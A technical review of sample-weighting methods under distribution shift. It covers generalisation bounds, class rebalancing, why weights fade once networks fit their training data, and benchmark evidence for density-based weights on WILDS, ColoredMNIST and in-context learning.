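Theorem 4.2 of Loukas and colleagues applies to any bounded weight function, including one that is only roughly proportional to 1/p. It bounds a classifier's expected loss on the uniform distribution u, with probability at least 1 − δ, by the sum of four terms:

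R_w + (β · L_ℓ · L_f + L_w) · E[W₁] + 2β · √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + ∫ |u(x) − p(x)w(x)| dx

- R_w is the weighted training loss.
- E[W₁] is the expected Wasserstein distance between the training distribution and a random sample of size n from it. The factor in front limits how much the weighted loss can change between neighbouring points. L_ℓ and L_f limit how quickly the loss and the classifier change, β is the largest weight, and L_w is the steepest slope of the weight function.
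- The last two terms are the ones that clipping trades against each other, as described earlier: the square root grows with β, and the integral is the remaining distance from uniform.

The table compares four weight functions for inputs between 0 and 1 with training density p(x) = 0.2 + 1.6x. Its last column is the sum of all the terms except R_w, for n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, L_ℓ · L_f = 1 and E[W₁] = 0.01.

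| Weight function | Largest weight β | Steepest slope L_w | Distance from uniform | Sum of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 1/√p, scaled to mean 1 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 1/p, capped at 2 | 2 | 6.4 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 1/p | 5 | 40 | 0 | 1.22 |

Full inverse-density weights reduce the distance from uniform to zero but make the other terms so large that the bound is useless for losses between 0 and 1. The cap gives the lowest sum because it changes the weights only in the sparsest part of the domain. But a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the ranking could differ for another density.

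A larger β and a steeper weight function allow a wider gap between the weighted training loss and its expected value. Loukas and colleagues describe this as a possible loss of generalisation to data from the training distribution. The link to in-distribution error is indirect because that error doesn't appear in the theorem.

The paper's main text gives the smoother weights as p(x)^τ, which would favour common samples for any positive τ. The appendix gives them as 1/p(x)^τ, which matches the purpose of the method and the experiments.

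The theorem also requires the weight function to be independent of the training set. Loukas and colleagues estimate it from held-out data in the main text, but in their experiments they fit the density to the training embeddings. Weights based on the model's losses are further from meeting this condition because they depend on the training labels as well as the inputs.

### Variance inflation from removing correlations

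The loss of effective sample size is especially severe for methods that try to make the input features statistically independent. Their purpose is to stop a model from relying on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause in the training data. One such method uses the weights

w(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂) ⋯ p(x_d) / p(x₁, …, x_d)

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* that these methods inflate the variance because they remove all correlations, including strong ones between features that are useful for prediction. For two Gaussian features with correlation ρ, the second moment of the ideal weights is (1 − ρ²)/√(1 − 4ρ²). At ρ = 0.4, this is 1.4, which reduces the effective sample size to about 71% of the actual sample size. At ρ = 0.5, it is infinite.

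Yu and colleagues reduce the variance by learning K sets of weights from different random starting points and averaging them. They split the expected squared error of the averaged weights into three parts:

squared bias + (variance of one set)/K + (1 − 1/K) · (covariance between sets)

If the correlation between any two sets of learned weights is 0.5, averaging ten sets reduces the variance to 55% of its original value, and adding more sets can't reduce it below 50%. Averaging also leaves the bias unchanged. It makes learned weights more reliable, but it can't solve the problem when even the ideal weights are extreme.

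### Rebalancing or adjusting the decision rule

Weights that depend on the label can lower in-distribution accuracy even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, because they change p(y | x). *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) studies the common case where one class is much rarer than the other, treating it as a shift from the imbalanced training distribution to a target distribution where both classes are equally common.

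Their example has two bell-shaped classes on a line. Suppose the centres are two standard deviations apart and the rare class makes up 10% of the data. The best possible classifiers for ordinary and balanced data then perform as follows:

| Classifier | Rare samples missed | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for ordinary data | 54% | 93% | 72% |
| Best for balanced data | 16% | 84% | 84% |

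The model loses 9 points of in-distribution accuracy because it finds more of the rare samples. No weighting method can avoid this tradeoff, because the inputs don't contain enough information to separate the classes.

Rebalancing adds copies or synthetic versions of rare samples until the classes are about equal in size. Xia and Klusowski bound the resulting excess loss on balanced data by the sum of the error of training on truly balanced data and a "cost of transfer", which depends on how well the added samples match the true rare class. For plain copying, which closely resembles weighting, this cost depends on the number of original rare samples, N₁, so copying 100 rare samples until there are 900 doesn't give the precision of 900 independent ones.

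SMOTE creates synthetic samples by perturbing existing ones. This adds a term of order N₁^(−1/d) to the bound, where N₁ is the number of rare samples and d is the number of input dimensions. For 1,000 rare samples, N₁^(−1/d) is 0.03 in 2 dimensions but 0.71 in 20. Xia and Klusowski therefore expect plain copying to work better in most high-dimensional problems, and their experiments support this.

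The alternative is to train with ERM and adjust the predictions afterwards, which Xia and Klusowski analyse as a plug-in estimator. If η(x) is the model's probability for the rare class, and π₁ and π₀ are the training shares of the rare and common classes, Bayes' rule gives the probability on balanced data:

π₀ · η(x) / [π₀ · η(x) + π₁ · (1 − η(x))]

If the rare class makes up 10% of the data, balancing the classes raises a rare-class probability of 0.25 to 0.75. Choosing the more likely class on balanced data therefore means predicting the rare class whenever its probability on the original data, η(x), is above 0.1. For a model that outputs the same probability for every input, this adjustment turns ERM's output of 0.1 into 0.5, which is also what training with a ninefold weight on the rare class produces.

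Adjusting the decision rule lets one model serve both purposes. The original probabilities remain available for ordinary data, and changing the assumed class shares doesn't require retraining. But the adjustment relies on η(x) being accurate for the samples that matter on the target, and a misspecified model trained with ERM may fit the rare class poorly. In that case, weighting during training can still give a better model. The formula also corrects only for a change in class shares. If the rare samples are unusual inputs rather than members of a rare class, p(y | x) stays the same and the predictions need no such adjustment.

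## Do weights still matter once a network fits all its training data?

A model has to trade off rare samples against common ones when it can't fit both. Large neural networks can often fit every training sample with almost no error, which is known as interpolation. Every loss is then near zero, so reweighting the samples can shift little error between rare and common ones.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. This effect faded during training and, for most ratios, had disappeared after 1,000 epochs. Changing the weights altered the labels no more than changing the random starting point did. On average, 82% of 17 differently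 weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their starting point. The first figure is helped by voting, because each weighting's label was the majority vote of nine networks.

The effect of weights can last longer than a normal training run. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. Fine-tuning BERT usually takes three or four epochs, but predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle.

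Removing samples from one class had a lasting effect. The network predicted that class less often, and weights meant to compensate didn't restore the balance.

### An example with two inputs

One example is the linear model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both parameters starting at zero. The training inputs are (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 1. The sample weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

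The inputs are orthogonal, so each sample changes only its own parameter. Each step multiplies a sample's error by 1 minus its weight, which is 0.1 for the first sample and 0.9 for the second. The last column shows how the prediction for a new input, (0.6, 0.8), changes.

| Weights | Steps | Error on first sample | Error on second sample | Prediction for new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | +0.08 |
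| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (ERM) | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

If the sign gives the predicted class, the unequal weights change the prediction after 10 steps but not after 100. By then, both errors are negligible and the solution is the same as without weights.

### The theorems for squared loss

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. The proof covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes importance weighting, group DRO and most other forms of DRO.

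For a linear model with more parameters than samples, the argument is short:

1. The gradient of each sample's loss is a multiple of its input, so every update is a combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights.
2. The total change in the parameters is therefore also such a combination.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly one such change fits all the labels. If the training error goes to zero, the model must end there.

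The solution depends on the data and the starting point but not on the weights. A second theorem shows that the training error goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and every weight settles at a positive value.

Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models throughout training because each parameter barely changes. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the sample weights settle at positive values, the outputs of wide, fully connected networks trained with weighting and with ERM eventually differ by at most the order of width^(−1/4). Making the networks 16 times as wide halves this bound.

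They also consider L2 regularisation, which here penalises moving the parameters away from their starting values. If the training loss of a regularised wide network still falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε. Regularisation too weak to stop the network from fitting its training data therefore can't give the sample weights much influence.

Their demonstration uses six images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits: five 0s and one 1. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters using ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. All three methods reached the same parameters, and did so again with L2 regularization at a strength of 0.1. At a strength of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three solutions differed. These results confirm the theorem for a case it covers, but are weak evidence about practical networks.

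### Classification losses

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the parameters of a classifier that fits all its data keep growing, and only their direction can converge. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to the same direction for any fixed weights between two positive bounds. This is the direction of the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given length.

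At a large margin m, the loss is about e^(−m), and

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 100 thus acts like a reduction of the margin by log 100 ≈ 4.6, which matters less as the margins grow. But the margins grow slowly, and the distance from the limit shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps. After a million steps, log t is about 14, so a shift of 4.6 can still matter. The effect disappeared in Byrd and Lipton's image networks within about 600,000 steps, so this estimate may overstate how long weights matter in deep networks.

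Xu and colleagues find that weights can still change how fast training converges, with faster convergence when samples with small margins have large weights. Up-weighting hard samples can therefore get a linear model to the same classifier sooner. If no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights still affect the final solution.

Zhai and colleagues extend the max-margin result to sample weights that change during training, provided that each weight stays above some positive level, the training error goes to zero and the direction of the model's parameters converges. For wide networks with this loss, their result covers only training with weak L2 regularisation, because without it the parameters grow until the linear approximation no longer holds.

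### Where the theorems stop

The network theorems cover very wide, fully connected networks, whereas ordinary networks change their internal features substantially during training. Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that the conclusion often carries over to ordinary networks, but a residual network, which has shortcut connections between layers, still showed an effect of the weights after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared when they removed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using batch statistics, but they couldn't explain why.

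The theorems also require long training. Language-model pretraining, which often passes over its data only about once, is usually far from this regime.

The weights also need to be positive. In the two-input example, the second error would stay at 1 if its weight were zero, which fits the finding that removing samples has a lasting effect. The linear theorems for squared loss assume linearly independent inputs. If the same image appears twice with different labels, no model can fit both, and the weights determine how close the prediction is to each label.

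### Early stopping

If weights matter mainly early in training, one option is to stop before their effect fades. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four MNIST classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common classes from each other by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With class weights, it had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

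They explain this order with a simplified model that treats each sample's embedding as freely adjustable and uses squared loss. Each distinction between classes corresponds to a singular value σ of the label matrix, which measures how much of the label variation that distinction accounts for. Learning a distinction takes time proportional to 1/σ. If common classes have R times as many samples as rare ones, the singular value for telling common classes apart is √R times the one for telling rare classes apart.

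Weights proportional to 1/√(class size) almost remove this difference. For R = 10, with the weights rescaled to a mean of 1, the formulas give these relative learning times:

| Distinction | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between common classes | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Between common and rare classes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Between rare classes | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Weighting speeds up learning of the rare classes much more than it slows learning of the common ones. The final solution is the same with and without weights, so weighting helps only before training reaches that solution. Choosing when to stop requires validation data that represent the target. Zhai and colleagues add that early stopping isn't always enough, citing the *WILDS* results among others.

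### Strong regularisation

Regularisation can preserve the effect of the weights by preventing the model from fitting the training data exactly. In the two-input example, with an L2 strength of μ, a sample with weight q keeps a fraction μ/(q + μ) of its initial error, so the weights have little effect if μ is much smaller than q.

| L2 strength μ | Error on first sample | Error on second sample | Prediction for new input |
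|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.14 |

The weights change the predicted class only at μ = 0.1, when half of the second sample's error remains. With equal weights, the prediction at that strength would be −0.17.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect in their networks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, probably because it doesn't stop the parameters from growing. They object that with L2 regularisation, the strength of the weighting depends on a seemingly unrelated setting, the regularisation strength μ. A weight of 5 can have almost no effect or a large one depending on μ, and the importance-weighting identity provides no way to choose μ.

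### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the problem lies in the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They replace it above a margin of β:

ℓ(m) = 1/(m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β

Below β, the loss can keep its usual logistic form. For a linear model that separates the data, gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimises

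Σᵢ wᵢ / mᵢ^α

among directions of length 1 with only positive margins. Scaling up the parameters shrinks every term by the same factor, so the weights never lose their influence. In the two-input example with α = 1, the first sample's margin ends up 9^(1/3) ≈ 2.1 times the second's. Under cross-entropy, the two margins would end up in a ratio of 1.

Because of the cube root, ordinary importance weights can be too weak. Wang and colleagues study an idealised problem with τ common samples for every rare one and a balanced target. They prove that test error is low when rare samples get a weight of about τ³ instead of the ordinary τ. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough.

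They tested the loss on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with a 10:1 imbalance, and on 2% of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. Blond men are the rarest group in that 2% sample, with 33 training images. The table shows per cent accuracy on balanced test sets. The stronger weights are the importance weights raised to the power of 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

| Training | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10: polynomial | CelebA: cross-entropy | CelebA: polynomial |
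|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past interpolation, no weights | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Past interpolation, importance weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Past interpolation, stronger weights | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Early stopping, importance weights | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Early stopping, stronger weights | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

Once a network fits all its training data, weights help only with the polynomial loss. But early stopping with ordinary cross-entropy does nearly as well on CIFAR-10 and better on CelebA, so the polynomial loss is mainly useful when training must continue to that point. Wang and colleagues normalise the weights over the whole training set, because normalising within each batch can make training unstable when a batch contains no samples from a group.

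Their worst-group results on CelebA are less favourable to weighting. After training to interpolation, cross-entropy scored 43.1% with or without importance weights, and a tuned polynomial loss scored 53.3%. Discarding samples until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points. Group DRO with cross-entropy reached 60.4%, which one wouldn't expect from the theorems, but the network is far from the idealised wide one and training stopped after a finite time.

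### Adjusting logits during training

Another approach changes the logits inside the training loss so that rare classes need larger margins. This differs from adjusting the decision rule after training. Some versions add a constant to each class's logit, and others multiply it by a class-dependent factor.

For a separable problem with two classes, subtracting a constant b from the rare class's margins changes its loss from e^(−m) to e^(−(m − b)), which equals e^b · e^(−m). This is the same as giving the class a weight of e^b, so the effect also fades. Multiplying the margins by 0.5 has a lasting effect, because a rare sample then needs twice the margin to reach the same loss. Zhai and colleagues note that earlier work also found that only the multiplicative adjustment affects the final classifier.

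The additive version can still help in practice. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10 task, Wang and colleagues report 66.9% for the additive loss, against 60.5% for plain cross-entropy and 67.3% for a tuned polynomial loss. The best additive setting corresponds to a weight of about 1,000 for the rare class, which may be large enough to matter throughout training. A loss with both adjustments reached 69.3%, but only 58.6% with settings from the range its developers recommended. Much of the difference between these methods may therefore come from tuning.

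### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features and fits a new linear classifier to them, usually on held-out data. The classifier has far fewer parameters than the full network, so it often can't fit every training sample perfectly, and the sample weights still affect the result.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for two Gaussian classes and squared loss. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of retraining samples, and let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and common classes. The weight that gives both classes the same error is

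ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight, and the second corrects for the limited number of samples. If errors in each class change steadily with the weight, this weight also minimises the error on the worse class. This weight exists only if δ < 2π₊, meaning there are fewer features than twice the number of rare samples. Beyond that point, the rare class has the higher error at any finite weight.

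Suppose the rare class makes up 20% of the data, δ is 0.2, and each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. Their equations then give:

| Method | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Inverse-frequency weight, 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight from the formula, 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding common samples to balance the classes | 9.1% | 9.1% |

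Weighting is clearly better than discarding data here, the opposite of the CelebA result for full networks. But the extra weight barely lowers the rare class's error and raises the common class's by 1.4 points.

In tests on CelebA and CIFAR-10, Stromberg and colleagues found that smaller retraining sets needed larger weights, as the formula predicts. With 20 samples, the formula's weight gave a clearly lower worst-class error than inverse-frequency weighting. To apply the formula, they had to replace the number of features with an "effective" number, two or three, based on how many directions capture 99% of the variance. They describe this step as rather heuristic.

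### Falling worst-group accuracy during training

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks without early stopping and balanced the classes by up-weighting or up-sampling the rare one. On two standard benchmarks, CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training and ended no better than it did without balancing.

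*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, December 2025) reported the same collapse after balancing the groups directly, so knowing the correct groups doesn't prevent it. Up-weighting and up-sampling both caused a dramatic drop on CelebA and CivilComments, and up-weighting also failed on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Average accuracy varied much less.

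LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, since training relies heavily on the few samples in the smallest group. The model would also return to ERM's performance if the effect of the weights faded, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The collapse is also a concern for two-stage methods that up-weight a first model's errors.

Removing common samples avoided the collapse. On Waterbirds, however, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, balancing the classes this way discarded many of the already scarce images of landbirds over water, and worst-group accuracy fell. A compromise is to remove some of the common class and then up-sample the rare class until the two are balanced. On CivilComments, removing data until the ratio was 3:1 and then up-sampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, higher than either technique alone.

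Last-layer retraining can repair much of the damage. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer of a collapsed, up-weighted network on class-balanced held-out data. Its worst-group accuracy returned to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's, which suggests that its features were still usable. Retraining brought no significant gain when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training set.

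## Does weighting by density or by an out-of-distribution detector work in practice?

Inverse-density weights have clearly improved out-of-distribution (OOD) results on one realistic benchmark, the iWildCam wildlife photographs, and have changed little on most others. Loukas and colleagues ran the broadest test, on seven benchmark datasets and a synthetic problem. Some of their gains came from balancing the labels rather than from density, and one depended on an unusual rule for choosing the final model.

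### From embeddings to weights

The method has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each training sample with a pretrained network, usually the one that is about to be fine-tuned.
2. Optionally reduce the number of dimensions, either to 256 with PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, or to 8 or 64 with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Fit a normalising flow to 90% of the embeddings, and stop when the likelihood of the other 10% no longer improves.
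4. Give each sample the weight 1/p̂(x), capped at the 0.99 quantile.
5. Fine-tune the network on the weighted loss, with the settings that the benchmark's developers chose for ERM.

Loukas and colleagues kept the exponent τ at 1 for simplicity, although a smaller value might have worked better on some datasets.

A label-conditioned variant estimates the density as p̂(x | y) · p(y), where p(y) is the label's share of the training set. It then divides the weight by p(y) again, so that rare labels count for more:

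w(x, y) = 1 / [p̂(x | y) · p(y)²]

Taken literally, this formula overcorrects for label imbalance. If two classes occupy equally large regions and make up 90% and 10% of the data, the rare class gets nine times the total weight of the common one, before any capping. Label conditioning therefore changes the label balance as well as the density, so plain label balancing is the right baseline for it.

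The synthetic problem has two classes in a unit square, with training points concentrated around the centre. Weighting lowered the error on uniform test data and on test sets built to be difficult but diverse. It helped about equally at every training-set size from 100 to 10,000. The conditions are close to ideal, because the flow only has to model two dimensions and the training distribution covers the whole square.

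### Wildlife photographs from new cameras

On iWildCam, the in-distribution (ID) test photographs come from the training cameras on other days, and the OOD photographs come from new cameras. The table shows macro F1, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Label balancing | 42.2 | 26.2 |
| Density weights | 48.1 | 31.5 |
| Density weights, PCA | 47.0 | 33.5 |
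| Density weights, label-conditioned | 50.1 | 34.9 |
| Density weights, PCA and label-conditioned | 49.8 | 35.5 |

The basic version's gain of 0.5 points on new cameras is smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 for ERM and 1.8 for the weighted model. The best version gains 4.5 points, well beyond that variation. Label balancing can't explain this gain by itself, since using it alone lowers OOD macro F1 by 4.8 points. The gain most likely comes from fitting a separate density for each species, which better identifies unusual photographs. It doesn't treat a photograph as unusual merely because the species is rare, and it picks out odd photographs of common species.

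Tuning probably contributed too. Loukas and colleagues searched over the type of dimension reduction and two ways of scaling the embeddings, which gives about eight configurations even without label conditioning, while ERM had only one. If all eight were equally good, picking the one with the best test score would add about 1 point by luck. They picked by validation loss, which should add less. This selection effect could explain much of the basic version's gain, but not a gain of 4.5 points.

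The ERM baseline's scores on CivilComments match those in the *WILDS* paper to the decimal, which suggests that the baselines are the published results rather than new runs. Small differences from the baselines could therefore also come from software or hardware.

Loukas and colleagues found that the ID validation and test photographs differ in distribution from the training photographs, though less than the photographs from new cameras do. The "ID" columns therefore measure performance under a mild shift. Because the experiment has no test set drawn from exactly the training distribution, the higher ID scores don't show that weighting works without reducing accuracy on ordinary data.

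The average accuracies on iWildCam are unusable in the October 2024 version of the paper. In all four rows for density weights, the ID and OOD test accuracies are identical, down to the standard deviations (for example, 76.1% ± 1.0 in both columns for the basic version). ERM's ID and OOD accuracies differ by 4.1 points, so this looks like a copying error. The macro F1 columns don't have this problem. Anyone who needs the accuracies should check a later version, such as the one Loukas and colleagues presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025.

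### Satellite images, reviews and code

The next table covers four more datasets from *WILDS*. In PovertyMap, the model predicts a measure of wealth from satellite images and is tested on new countries. In FMoW, it identifies what a satellite image shows and is tested on later years. In Amazon, it predicts the star rating of a product review and is tested on new reviewers. In Py150, it predicts the next token in code and is tested on new repositories. PovertyMap scores are correlations, and the rest are accuracies in per cent. The reduced version uses UMAP for PovertyMap and PCA for the other three.

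| Dataset and measure | ERM: ID | ERM: OOD | Density weights: ID | Density weights: OOD | Reduced: ID | Reduced: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap, overall | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| PovertyMap, worst group | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| FMoW, overall | 59.7 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3 | 32.3 | 57.4 | 33.6 | 57.8 | 33.7 |
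| Amazon, average | 74.7 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile reviewer | 57.3 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150, all tokens | 74.5 | 69.6 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Py150, class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 67.2 |

On PovertyMap, the weights helped more in countries seen in training than in new ones. The worst group's correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.65 in the seen countries but only from 0.45 to 0.47 in new ones, where it varied by 0.10 between country splits. This fits the support condition, since many images from new countries lie outside the training support. The label-conditioned flow sometimes failed numerically on this dataset.

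The FMoW results show a small version of the trade-off expected from theory. Accuracy in the worst region rose by 1.4 points on later images, while overall accuracy and both ID scores fell slightly. The gain could be due to chance, since each method had three runs and standard deviations were about 1 point. The gain was larger on the OOD validation set, at 3.1 points, but *WILDS* experiments use that set to choose the model.

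Results on Amazon and Py150 do not support using the weights. The drops on Py150 are small but clear, since repeated runs on the OOD test set differed by only about 0.1 points. The method may also suit this task badly. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a piece of code, so a rare function name in an otherwise ordinary file has little effect on the weight.

Loukas and colleagues attribute the weak results on FMoW, Amazon, Py150 and CivilComments to poorly fitting densities, and they plot the estimated log-likelihoods to show the poor fit. This explanation is plausible, given the problems with density scores in high dimensions. But they judge the fit by eye and give no threshold for predicting whether the weights will help. They also don't say which embeddings to use for a given task.

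### Label balance on CivilComments

The effects of density and label balance are easiest to tell apart on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, the rarer class. The scores are test accuracies in per cent, and those for the baselines are averages over five runs.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Label balancing | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Density weights | 92.1 | 55.7 |
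| Density weights, PCA | 92.0 | 55.8 |
| Density weights, label-conditioned | 89.9 | 68.0 |
| Density weights, PCA and label-conditioned | 90.1 | 69.4 |

Density weights alone do not improve worst-group accuracy. The label-conditioned versions raise it by 12 to 13 points, but label balancing raises it just as much, with about the same loss in average accuracy, and doesn't require a flow, a cap or a choice of embeddings. The table is therefore not strong evidence for density weighting.

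### ColoredMNIST and the choice of model

ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits in two classes, coloured so that the colour usually matches the label. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in the +90% group, 80% in the +80% group and 10% in the −90% group. Each column of the table shows the accuracy on one group after training on the other two, so the last column tests a model on images whose colour usually matches the wrong label.

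| Training | How the model was chosen | +90% | +80% | −90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Validation, with early stopping | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 |
| Density weights | Validation, no early stopping | 71.6 | 72.6 | 10.1 |
| Density weights, UMAP and label-conditioned | Validation, no early stopping | 70.4 | 73.6 | 10.8 |
| ERM | Closest to its starting point | 66.9 | 71.4 | 11.0 |
| Density weights | Closest to its starting point | 70.7 | 70.9 | 12.0 |
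| Density weights, UMAP and label-conditioned | Closest to its starting point | 69.5 | 72.7 | 37.0 |

The rule in the last three rows is to choose the configuration whose parameters changed least during training. Loukas and colleagues derive it from a separate theorem, which bounds the error on diverse test data when training changes a pretrained model only slightly. Only combining this rule with UMAP and label-conditioned weights raises accuracy on the hardest group far above 10%, to 37.0% with an uncertainty of 10.7 points.

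Guessing would score 50% on this task, so a score of 37% doesn't show that the model learned to read the digits. A model that relies on colour scores 10%, and any change that makes its colour-based predictions less certain moves the score towards 50%. A rule that favours models close to their starting point could raise the score by selecting one that has learned little.

The weights themselves could have the same effect. In the standard version of this benchmark, a quarter of the labels contradict the digit's shape. Consider a training image for the −90% test whose shape and colour point to different labels. Colour matches the label in 85% of these training images overall, so the label follows the colour with probability

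(0.25 · 0.85) / (0.25 · 0.85 + 0.75 · 0.15) ≈ 0.65

Weights that depend only on the image can't change the probability of a label given that image, so even with a perfect density estimate, colour would still predict the label better than shape. The relation between image and label also changes across groups, although Loukas and colleagues treat the dataset as covariate shift because the images occupy the same region in all groups. Exact label-conditioned weights change the probability to 0.5, because they make every image equally common under both labels. This removes the information in both shape and colour. Only an accuracy well above 50% would show that the model had learned the shape.

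### When the density is known exactly

If poor density estimates were the main obstacle, weights based on the true density should do much better. Azizian and Hasan (2026) tested such weights in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the model's parameters. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on numerical tasks such as linear regression. Each regression task has its own eight coefficients θ, and the model sees up to 64 input-output examples.

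They drew θ from a known distribution π centred on zero, then tested the model on tasks centred increasingly far from zero. Models trained on distributions with heavier tails, which produce extreme tasks more often, did worse on regression tasks near the centre and better on distant ones. This advantage on distant tasks disappeared when the number of training tasks was limited.

A further experiment used the same task distribution π but weighted each task in proportion to 1/π(θ), which made the weighted distribution roughly uniform over the range of training tasks. This setup has no classes to balance and no density model to tune, so any gain comes from density weighting alone.

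The weights gave only small gains. For linear regression with tasks from a Student-t distribution, which has heavy tails, they lowered the error slightly at large shifts. For predicting a random process that keeps returning to its mean, they helped somewhat with the Student-t distribution, mainly at large shifts, and almost not at all with the generalised normal distribution, whose tails are lighter. Drawing the tasks from a heavier-tailed distribution with the same variance gave clearer gains at large shifts.

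Azizian and Hasan prove a bound that helps explain this. After T examples, the leading term in an ideal model's error on a task θ\* is proportional to

log(1/π(θ\*)) / T

Making a task ten times as common lowers the numerator by only 2.3, so even large weights help modestly, and they help less when the model sees more examples.

Weighting by density can greatly increase variance. Suppose θ has a standard Gaussian distribution in eight dimensions, and exact weights make it uniform within three standard deviations of zero along each axis. The effective sample size then falls by a factor of about 340,000. A better density estimate would not help, because the weights are already correct.

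### Weighting whole clusters

One way to make density weights less erratic is to estimate them for groups of similar samples. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, published in October 2026, sort the training samples into 10 or 20 clusters and give each sample in cluster k the weight

w = 1 / [n_k · L_k^β · D_k^γ]

Here n_k is the number of samples in the cluster, D_k is its average density, and L_k is its average loss plus a penalty for predictions that are unstable across conditions. The exponents β and γ are usually 0.5 or 1. The method gives more weight to rare samples (those in small, sparse clusters) but less weight to hard ones (those in clusters that the model predicts badly).

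The full method also adds synthetic data, so the table shows results for the real data alone to isolate the effect of the weights. It gives accuracy in per cent for Gas Sensor and Scania, a dataset of truck failures. For C-MAPSS and MetroPT-3, which concern the condition of machines, it gives root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Weights | Gas Sensor | Scania | C-MAPSS | MetroPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
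| Equal (ERM) | 64.79 | 90.83 | 45.49 | 0.5104 |
| Density ratio | 66.00 | 91.04 | 45.47 | 0.5088 |
| Density ratio, second estimator | 44.14 | 88.97 | 45.76 | 0.5016 |
| Clusters | 66.15 | 91.46 | 45.44 | 0.5097 |

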